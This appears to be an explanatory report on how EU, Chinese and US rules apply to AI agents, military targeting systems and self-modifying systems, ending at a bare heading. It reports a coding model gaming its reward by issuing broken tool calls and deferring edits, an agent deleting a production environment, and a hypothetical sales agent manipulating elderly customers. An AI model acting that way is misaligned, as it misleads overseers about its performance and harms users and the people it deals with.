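# How AI governance frameworks treat autonomous agents, military decision systems and self-modifying systems

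## What agents, military decision systems and self-modifying systems are

AI governance frameworks are the laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments through which governments and companies try to control how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Many of the rules now in force date from roughly 2022 to 2024, when the AI systems most people knew were generative models, which produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. Three other kinds of system raise different problems. An AI agent plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools that change things outside itself. A military decision system helps to choose what or whom to attack, or makes the choice alone. A self-modifying system changes its own memory, instructions, code, tools or model weights after release, or helps to build its successor. Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them,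 that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. A system can belong to all three kinds, as does a planning agent on an army staff that keeps notes between tasks.

### From output to action

If a chatbot writes malicious code, the code does nothing until somebody runs it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, argues that agents pose a new risk because they can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website, whereas chatbots often cause harm when users act on what the model wrote. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) similarly contrasts the artefacts that generative models produce with the outcomes that agents bring about. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data protection authority, compares the definitions that several European bodies use and also distinguishes agents by their ability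 to change the state of other systems. By that test, a chatbot that only searches the web is not an agent, but one that sends an email is.

An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in the software around the model. A language model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer gives the model a description of the available tools, such as a database, a browser or a payment system. When the model writes a request in the right format, ordinary software executes it and returns the result to the model as text. Engineers call this process function calling and the surrounding software the harness. The same model can therefore power a chatbot in one product and an agent that issues payments in another.

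Suppose someone at a company gives an agent the goal of refunding every customer the company charged twice in March. The model plans to find the double charges, remove those already refunded, and pay the rest. It then makes a tool call, a query to the payments database, which returns 212 double charges, nine of them on cards that have since expired. The model now adds a sub-goal, an intermediate aim that serves the original goal. It needs to find another way to pay nine people. It might search the customer records for bank details, write to the customers, or leave them out. Nobody at the company specified this step, and perhaps nobody thought of it. The model keeps planning, making calls, and revising its plan based on the results until its output marks the task as complete, or until a person or a preset limit stops it.

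*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines agents by the fact that a language model determines their actions, and the number and order of those actions, while the system is running. An assessor therefore cannot list the steps beforehand. An assessor also cannot judge a step alone, because its meaning depends on the steps before it. For example, reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but emailing an outsider straight after reading the file may be a data leak.

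*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need a person to confirm every action to agents that complete many steps without confirmation. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their catalogue only if it reliably made at least three tool calls by itself, accepted a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, and had write access to a computer.

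There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, found about ten in use, according to Darous. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that split a task between them. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its general definitions cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

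### Three military cases

Public debate tends to run together three uses of AI in war.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human to approve. It might compare drone footage, intercepted calls and old strike records, then return a list of buildings with a score beside each. Formally, it resembles a generative model, since a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. How effective that review is as a safeguard depends on the reviewer's time and information, and on how many recommendations arrive in an hour.

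A lethal autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. States have spent years negotiating a characterisation along these lines. Such a weapon need not contain a language model or anything else that learns. The Phalanx gun, which navies have mounted on warships since 1980, can search for, track and fire on incoming missiles in automatic mode. A person switches it on but does not choose each target.

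The newest case is a general-purpose agent used for military planning. A staff officer might ask one to compare supply routes, draft orders or propose courses of action, and it would go through the same loop as the refund agent. Although the agent wasn't built for targeting, its sub-goals can include it. For example, a request to plan a river crossing may produce, several steps in, a list of enemy positions to destroy first. The agent is then acting as a decision-support system without having gone through whatever review an army gives such systems.

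International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds people who use any of the three. Whatever software they rely on, they must distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions before attacking.

### Four degrees of self-modification

The term "self-modifying" covers changes ranging from saving a note to producing a new model, and these differ greatly in practice. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes as the work of an "improver" I, which takes a component X and feedback Φ and returns a new version, X′ = I(X; Φ). The component may be the model's weights or part of the harness, which includes memory, tools and workflows. The improver may be a team of engineers, a training program or the agent itself.

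**Notes and memory.** The shallowest change alters only what the agent reads before it starts work. ChatGPT has had memory since February 2024. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the agent's memory. Customers can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically. Dreaming launched as a research preview, but memory itself is routine in 2026.

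Memory can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without any change to its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model on 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a financial database, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time without any record of earlier tasks, and 49.4% with the best method of showing it past attempts. With that method, it also often skipped inspecting and verifying the task in front of it. Testing the model alone would have missed both effects.

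**Tools, code and instructions.** An agent can write a script and save it for later use, or rewrite the instructions and workflows that govern its own operation. Agents routinely write code. Nannini and colleagues, for example, list coding agents that generate code, test it, commit it to a repository and deploy it to a staging server. Such agents can easily keep some of that code for their own later use. This overlaps with memory, because a saved note reading "always run the conversion script first" works as an instruction. Saving scripts and instructions is now common among coding agents, but redesigning their own workflow or control code without supervision is less common. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes full self-evolution without human intervention as an aspiration. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds that systems can retain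 useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them.

**Weight updates after release.** Most AI developers train a model, freeze its weights and then release it. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) observes that even agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn through trial and reward, typically stop learning once deployed. One reason to freeze the weights is that test reports and sign-offs apply to a particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the loss of that certification as the main constraint on learning after release, ahead of computing time.

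Cursor, which makes a code editor, is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests for regressions and, if the results are good, releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Some of what the model learned was unwelcome. At one stage the training data left out examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts were not penalized. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking users questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The engineers noticed this through monitoring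 and changed the reward.

People run that loop, so "self-modifying" fits it only loosely. Gao and colleagues would reserve their term for agents that drive the learning themselves. The distinction may matter little to a customer who tested Monday's version and is using Tuesday's. Frequent retraining is still rare. Cursor calls its own practice unusual and says most other providers release a new model every few months.

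Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system designs and creates a better one, which then creates a better one again, and so on. Parts of this are now normal practice in the leading laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* described that model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". In September, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). Anthropic will publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Also in September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for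 well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

Whether this already amounts to recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, which differs between the companies. Some count any feedback from AI into the next model, which has gone on for years. Others require that AI do the work without people, which no company has announced. Liu and colleagues add a stricter condition, that the improver itself must get better, because a system can produce a series of better agents by a method that never changes. Wen concludes that studies have not yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

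### What a rule consists of

A legal rule about AI has five parts, which the EU AI Act's rules for a recruitment agent illustrate. The agent screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails. The trigger is what makes the rule apply, here the use of AI in recruitment, which the Act lists as high-risk. The duty-bearer is whoever must comply, here mainly the company that developed the agent. The duty is what that company must do, which is to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The check is how compliance is verified, which for a high-risk system starts with a conformity assessment before release. The sanction is the penalty for a breach, here a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For listed uses such as recruitment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027. A rule can fail at any of the five points. For example, even a severe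 fine has no effect on a system that the trigger doesn't cover.

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. If a software firm sells a recruitment agent to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A third company often supplies the agent's general-purpose AI model, which is the Act's term for a model that can do many distinct tasks and that others can build into many systems. Nannini and colleagues stress that the model and the system are then regulated separately, with duties that may fall on different companies.

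Rules also differ in force. Regulators and courts can impose penalties for breaking binding law. Technical standards turn broad legal duties into requirements that engineers can test. Following a standard is usually optional, but a provider that follows a European harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. According to Nannini and colleagues, most of the standards for high-risk AI were still working drafts in April 2026, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year. Voluntary frameworks include companies' own safety policies and the commitments they sign at summits, and a company that breaks one usually faces embarrassment rather than a legal penalty. Some instruments are voluntary but support binding law. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, but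 the duties it helps them meet are legally binding.

### Generative AI laws first, agents second

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 required disclosure of deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Darous, its first version was only a language model. Chinese rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services followed in August. EU legislators added a chapter on general-purpose AI models to the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. In September 2024 California's governor signed bills on election deepfakes and on marking AI-made content.

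Web searches for "AI agent" rose sharply only from November 2024. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025, 24 were released or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT added support for the main standard for connecting models to outside applications in June 2025. In February 2026, CIANum, a French government advisory council, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in the Agentic Age* that debate had centred on language models and chat assistants since 2022 and was only then widening.

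The order of events explains what these laws emphasize better than it explains what they cover. The AI Act's definition of an AI system already mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and possible "adaptiveness after deployment", and Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent meets every part of that definition. Detailed guidance came late, and the European Commission still describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

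## Labelling and deepfake laws applied to systems that act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 50 of the AI Act, already set out in detail what an agent must tell the people it deals with. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Like China's labelling measures and the US Take It Down Act, it covers AI-made content. Together, the three laws address four steps: software generates the content, the provider marks it, a person learns where it came from, and a platform removes it if it is unlawful.

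### From generation to removal

Suppose a campaign group uses an AI video generator to make a clip in which a real minister announces a tax that does not exist. The generator's provider must mark the clip in a form that software can read and make available a way to detect the mark. The mark may be metadata, which is a record stored in the video file, or a watermark, which is a pattern worked into the content itself. If someone films the screen, the metadata is lost but a watermark might survive. Text can also carry a watermark. The software slightly favours some words over equally plausible ones, and a detector programmed with that preference tests for it statistically. In August 2026, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its model Claude (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

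Article 50 lets providers choose their marking technique, provided that, as far as technically feasible, the marks work reliably and other companies' tools can read them. Signing a voluntary code of practice from June 2026 is one accepted way to comply. Signatories agree to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add their marks.

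As the deployer, the campaign group must visibly label the clip as AI-made and cannot rely on the hidden mark. Obvious satire or fiction needs only a lighter notice. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A private individual who makes the same clip for purely personal reasons does not have to label it, although the generator must still mark it.

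Removal depends on other laws. A label does not make unlawful content lawful, and a platform that only passes the clip on is neither a provider nor a deployer under the AI Act. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to process notices of illegal content but sets no fixed deadline. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. The Act does not cover the minister's clip because nothing in it is intimate.

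Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, so it now intervenes before such images reach a platform. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

China gives platforms a larger part in labelling. Its measures, in force since 1 September 2025, build on the 2023 rules on synthetic media. Services that generate content must add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. When someone uploads a file, the platform checks the metadata and tells viewers whether the content is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made. It uses "suspected" when a file carries no mark but the platform finds traces of generation.

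### What an agent must disclose, and to whom

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission applies this to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate, conclude contracts or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is AI to anyone it deals with, not only its user, and must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

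A provider often cannot know in advance who its agent will interact with, so it must build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, including an employee answering for a company. This duty still applies when the work is split among several agents, if one of them talks to a person. The agent must also identify itself as an AI to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

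The form of disclosure depends on the channel. An email can carry an AI label at the top. On the telephone, the agent should say at the start that it is an AI, and repeat this during longer calls where appropriate. A distinctive tone is not enough by itself. No separate format exists for negotiation. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or complaints, and where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. If someone asks whether they are talking to a machine, the agent has to tell them. Calling itself an "assistant" does not count as disclosure, and neither does a line in the terms and conditions.

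There are two exceptions:

- **Obvious cases.** The provider need not inform people if the artificial nature of the interaction is obvious. The Commission limits this to situations that leave almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. A stranger who receives an agent's email will rarely be in that position.
- **Law enforcement.** Systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are exempt, so an AI undercover agent may keep quiet. A police chatbot through which the public reports crimes may not.

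The duty does not apply when an agent drafts an email and an employee properly reviews it and sends it as the main correspondent, because the recipient is then dealing with the employee. It is not enough that a human could have intervened. Calls between machines are also outside the duty, provided that the output is not meant to reach a person. Open-source systems are not exempt. Nor are agents that consumers use privately, because the law frees private users only from the duties of a deployer, and this duty belongs to the provider.

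Because of that allocation, a company that buys an agent and tells it to pose as human does not appear to breach any duty of its own under this part of Article 50, unless it has changed the system enough to become a provider. Consumer law on misleading practices may fill this gap when the other party is a consumer.

The instruction to reveal the agent's principal is also legally uncertain because it comes from non-binding guidelines. Article 50 itself requires only that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The Commission has since posted translations.

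### A telephone call, a valve and a forged photograph

Suppose a furniture maker's AI purchasing agent telephones a timber supplier to ask for an earlier delivery and bargain over the surcharge, and a sales clerk answers. The guidelines are clearest on this case. At the start of the call, the agent must disclose that it is an AI system and that it is calling for the furniture maker, even though the clerk represents a company.

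The agent's voice is synthetic audio, so the marking duty may also apply. The European Commission allows an exemption for live content that nobody records or stores, if marking is not technically feasible and the listener knows the content is AI-made. An unrecorded call might qualify, but one that the supplier records for training probably would not. If the furniture maker had cloned its purchasing manager's voice for the agent, the voice could be a deepfake, in which case the furniture maker, as deployer, would have to disclose it.

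Article 50 serves its purpose here because the clerk knows that an AI system is calling and can decide how far to trust it. But the disclosure does not limit what the agent may agree to. An agent with a €500 budget for the surcharge could accept €5,000 and still comply with Article 50.

Suppose a water company's agent monitors pressure readings and decides to open a valve from 40% to 70%. It sends the new setting to the control system through a software interface, and a motor turns the valve. Nobody reads the message, and labelling it would not change how the control system behaves.

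Several passages in the European Commission's guidelines put this sequence outside the marking duty. Sensor readings are recordings of the physical world, and the duty does not cover short strings of numbers, web requests, computer code or messages that one machine sends to another for automatic processing. The duty to inform does not apply either, because no person is interacting with the system. China's labelling rules cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and the Take It Down Act covers intimate images. The new setting could flood a street and seriously harm residents without exposing them to any content.

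The result changes if the agent first asks an engineer to approve the new setting. Because it is then interacting with a person, it should identify itself as an AI when it asks, unless this is obvious to the engineer as trained staff. If the company later removes the approval step, the disclosure duty at that step disappears too, even though the valve moves just as far. At the point of action, Article 50 therefore applies least to the agents that act most independently. Whether the water company's system counts as high-risk is a separate question under the Act.

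The third case involves content, but a machine processes it first. An army's decision-support system collects pictures from drones, satellites and social media. Someone posts a fabricated photograph of a rocket launcher behind a school. The software extracts the location, combines it with other reports and raises the site's place on a list of possible targets. An officer then reviews the list, but may see only the site's score.

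The photograph is probably a deepfake under the AI Act, whose definition covers objects such as the launcher. But the duties fall on the provider of the image generator and on whoever used it, and a forger trying to misdirect an army has no reason to comply. The Take It Down Act does not apply. A Chinese platform might flag the picture as suspected AI content, but that warning is meant for human viewers, and a program that copies only the image may not pick it up.

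A machine-readable mark could help here, because software can look for it. The European Commission wants detection tools that ideally run locally and fit into isolated networks, which would suit a military system. But Article 50 does not require the army to run such a tool, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A missing mark also proves little, because the picture may be authentic, it may come from a generator that adds no marks, or someone may have removed the mark.

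The definition is also limited to content that falsely appears to a person to be authentic or truthful. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. The guidelines treat technical alterations that hardly affect human judgement as too minor to create a deepfake, so an image altered in this way may well escape the rule, even though it could mislead a targeting system more reliably than a crude forgery.

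### What agents could borrow from content rules

The European Commission describes the purpose of Article 50 as reducing impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud, so it would be unfair to judge the article by its effect on equipment such as a valve. The Commission also explains that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful under the rest of the Act. The code of practice mentions health and safety in its statement of aims, quoted in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), but this repeats the Act's general aim, and the provisions on dangerous equipment are elsewhere. Criticising Article 50 for not controlling equipment is fair only as a reply to someone who cites labelling laws as evidence that agents are already under control.

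Some of the tools for labelling content could also be used for agents. The guidelines suggest that agents disclose their identity verifiably, and mention the EU's digital identity wallets as a place to store proof of who an agent is and what it is authorized to do. The same cryptography that signs a video's metadata can sign a command. The water company's agent would use a secret key to sign each new valve setting. The controller would check the signature, refuse commands from unknown senders or outside the sender's permitted range, and keep a record. After a flood, an investigator could establish which agent sent the command and under whose authority. Several proposals for agent identifiers use this idea.

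A signature shows where a command came from, but not whether it was wise. An authorised agent with a bad plan will still pass every identity check, and the permitted range protects the street only if an engineer has set it correctly. In the case of the forged photograph, signing genuine pictures may be more useful than marking false ones. An army could equip its own drones to sign what they record and give unsigned images less weight, but it would still have to decide how to treat a photograph from a resident's phone.

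### China's rules on agents

China has begun to write rules specifically for agents. On 8 May 2026 its internet regulator, main planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued Implementation Opinions on agents, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Opinions define agents by their capacity for autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The definition does not mention content, so it could cover a system that only adjusts valves.

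The Opinions, translated into English in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. For the water company, this would mean deciding in advance which valve settings the agent may change by itself. For important uses, the Opinions also call for exploring verifiable records of agents' actions, possibly using blockchain, and for registration platforms that would give agents digital identities.

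Under the Opinions, supervision is to vary with risk. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit and may require filing with the authorities, testing and product recalls. Office and entertainment agents will be governed mostly by self-assessment and the rules of platforms and industry bodies. Unlike Article 50, this approach starts from the decision and the setting in which the agent makes it. But the Opinions are mainly a work programme for officials. Many clauses call for research or exploration, and none lists the permitted uses in sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs calls the approach "deploy first, govern along the way".

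More specific documents followed in the autumn. China has published seven national standards on connecting agents to one another, according to the Xinhua report *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026). On 4 November, Tencent, Alibaba and other companies released a voluntary convention with eight commitments, including better security and protection of users' rights, according to *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (财经网, 2026).

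Two days later the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026), a Xinhua report, describes its main requirements. The notice tightens control over agents' permissions and how they carry out tasks, and adds risk assessment to the approval these devices need before connecting to a network. Anyone who updates the agent over the air must first draw up a plan, submit it for expert assessment and consult on it. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. These checks concern what an agent does, and they continue after the device goes on sale. However, they apply because the agent comes inside a consumer device, so they would probably not cover the water company's agent, which would normally run on a server.

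## How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so it applies the same tests to them as to other software, and an agent's legal class depends mostly on the purpose its provider states. The European Commission calls the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents" on its AI Act Service Desk, a website that answers companies' questions about the law.

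### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as "machine-based", which clearly describes the earlier example of an agent that refunds customers whom a company charged twice. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers the agent whether it pays customers unprompted or asks an employee to confirm each payment. The definition adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", an agent that forgets everything between tasks still qualifies, though one with a memory fits more obviously.

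The system must also have "explicit or implicit objectives". The instruction to refund double charges is explicit. Nobody told the agent to look for the bank details of customers with expired cards, but "implicit" seems broad enough to cover such a sub-goal.

The Act's definition of an AI system excludes other software mainly through the word "infers", which requires a system to work out from its input how to produce its output. The agent does this when it reads a list of expired cards and chooses what to try next. A script that refunds every charge matching a programmer's fixed rule does not, so it falls outside the Act even if it moves more money than the agent.

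The only part of the definition that raises doubt about agents is its list of outputs, which names predictions, content, recommendations and decisions but not actions. However, the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, and a tool call is in any case text that carries a decision. The outputs must also be able to influence physical or virtual environments, which describes a completed refund better than a chatbot's reply. For this reason Bristows, a law firm, argues that an agent fits the definition more fully than a chatbot does.

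It can be hard to tell how many AI systems a product contains. Suppose a coordinating agent passes job applications to three others, which read the CVs, score them and book the interviews. According to Bristows, the four agents may count as one system or several, depending on whether a company sells the other three separately or uses them only as internal parts. The number of systems affects how many conformity assessments the provider has to arrange.

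The Act classifies the general-purpose model underlying an agent under different rules from those for AI systems. The European Commission explains that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk, a status that gives the developer heavier duties.

### Banned practices and the high-risk list

Some uses are illegal for every AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and emotion recognition in workplaces. An office agent that scored employees' moods on video calls would break the ban on emotion recognition, unless it served a medical or safety purpose.

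For agents, the Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A sales agent trained to win renewals might learn to frighten confused elderly customers into staying. Because an agent can learn such a tactic without anyone designing it, the Commission warns that providers may need to build in safeguards during development.

Below the bans sits the high-risk class, which Article 6 defines by two routes. One covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The other covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

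- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, including access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists particular uses within each of these areas, and the list is exhaustive, so working in one of the areas does not by itself make an agent high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, the deciding factor is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. Article 3(12) defines that purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

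The guidelines add that human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within the list, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by having an employee approve each ranking. By the same logic, although the guidelines do not spell this out, removing the employee does not put an agent into the class if its purpose was never on the list. Autonomy is part of the definition of an AI system but has almost no effect on the system's risk class. It otherwise matters only for the duties the Act imposes, where Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's autonomy and risk.

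Nannini and colleagues show the effect by mapping nine kinds of agent to the laws they trigger. Most of the nine share the same design, a language model that calls tools. Six of them show how far the results differ:

| Agent | Typical actions | Class under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Searches the web and databases, writes summaries | Transparency duties only, unless its work feeds a high-risk decision |
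| Customer service | Looks up orders, issues refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk as part of certain credit or insurance decisions |
| Finance | Checks invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses a person's creditworthiness |
| IT operations | Restarts, scales and patches services | High-risk for some uses in critical infrastructure |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejections | High-risk |
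| Clinical | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |

Nannini and colleagues trace these differences to three variables: the domain, the kind of external action, and whose rights the action affects. The draft guidelines illustrate the third. An employment agency's tool that ranks candidates for a vacancy is high-risk, but a tool that ranks vacancies for a candidate, and shows the results only to that candidate, is not on the high-risk list. Both tools compare CVs with job descriptions and could use the same model.

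The kind of action an agent takes matters less under the AI Act than under other laws. The Cyber Resilience Act may apply if an agent's code goes into connected products, and the Digital Services Act may apply if an agent publishes posts on a platform. Under the AI Act, however, an agent can take a drastic action without changing class. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, attribute a 13-hour regional outage at Amazon's cloud business to a coding agent that deleted a live production environment. Annex III has no entry for software development, so such an agent would not normally be high-risk, even if it can delete production systems.

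### Exemptions for minor tasks

A provider whose system does fall under Annex III can still take it out of the high-risk class if the system does only minor work. Article 6(3) sets four conditions, and meeting any one is enough:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
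- it prepares for an assessment.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. In recruitment, its draft guidelines would exempt software that books interviews, acknowledges applications, files CVs in a searchable database or checks a lawyer's bar membership, but not software that scores or ranks applicants or sorts material into "useful" and "less useful". A system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, so an agent that shortlists applicants will almost always be profiling them.

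The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can later review the classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

A developer could split a recruitment agent into modules and claim an exemption for each one that looks harmless. The draft guidelines prevent this by treating modules as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and they expressly apply this rule to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Procedural functions that are genuinely separable can stay exempt. One passage seems to go further and deny the exemption to anything that forms part of an agentic system, but the earlier paragraph it cites for support deals with a different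 subject. The narrower reading, under which separable functions can stay exempt, fits the rest of the text better.

The guidelines do not resolve the other difficulty, which comes from sub-goals. Suppose a provider sells an agent that only books interviews, and documents its exemption properly. An employer gives the agent 300 applicants and 40 interview slots, so the agent adds a step, reading the CVs and inviting the 40 applicants who look strongest. Annex III covers this kind of selection. But the provider had to classify the agent by its intended purpose before selling it, and that purpose has not changed. An authority could still challenge the classification, perhaps by arguing that the provider should have described or limited the agent's functions more precisely. Until then the agent would probably remain formally exempt.

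### An agent sold for "any office task"

The supermarket chain in the earlier example bought a dedicated recruitment agent, so the firm that built it was clearly the provider. Suppose the chain instead buys a general-purpose agent, advertised for "any office task", and uses it for email and invoices. Months later, a personnel manager uploads 400 applications for a store manager's job and asks for the ten best.

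The Act lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use, and profiling rules out an exemption. Some company must therefore take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. Under the general principles in the European Commission's draft guidelines, the vendor's paperwork largely determines which company that is.

If the vendor presents its agent as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose is deemed to include them, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. CV screening is both for an office agent that can read documents. The vendor has then been the provider of a high-risk system since the day it put the agent on sale, even if no customer has ever used it to rank applicants, and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

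A vendor cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if the rest of its material contradicts it. Suppose the terms forbid use in recruitment, but a video on the sales page shows a personnel manager using the product to shortlist candidates. Under the guidelines, the exclusion would not count, because any limit should be clear, concrete and coherent across all the vendor's materials.

Finally, suppose the vendor has excluded recruitment everywhere and taken down the video. The agent was not high-risk when the chain bought it, but the chain changed its intended purpose by directing it to screen applicants. Under Article 25, a customer that does this becomes the provider, so the chain must now manage the risks, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment for software it did not build. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help with information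 and documentation. That obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so the chain may have to do this work without the vendor's help.

One manager's request may not be enough to change a system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify whether the change requires a company decision, repeated use, or only a prompt. In any of these cases, supplying the underlying model does not by itself make the supplier the provider of the recruitment system.

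DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) takes the position that the user of a multi-purpose tool, rather than its supplier, defines the intended purpose. That fits the vendor who consistently excludes recruitment as a use, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use the provider intends. DLA Piper accepts that the guidelines complicate its position because, in its view, they effectively create a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and many suppliers openly advertise their products for personnel work, legal research and public-sector decisions.

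Nannini and colleagues describe two options for a vendor. It can restrict the agent's purpose by contract and by technical means, or design the agent for the strictest class it can foresee. Vendors will probably prefer the first because it is cheaper. A technical restriction, such as making the agent decline to rank CVs, would protect applicants. Under the draft guidelines, however, a vendor is judged by how it describes and presents the agent, and is not expressly required to block the excluded use. A vendor could therefore sell an agent that can screen applicants well, consistently tell customers not to use it that way, and leave the high-risk duties to any customer who does.

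The draft, like the transparency guidelines, is not binding. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### Whether agents need a category of their own

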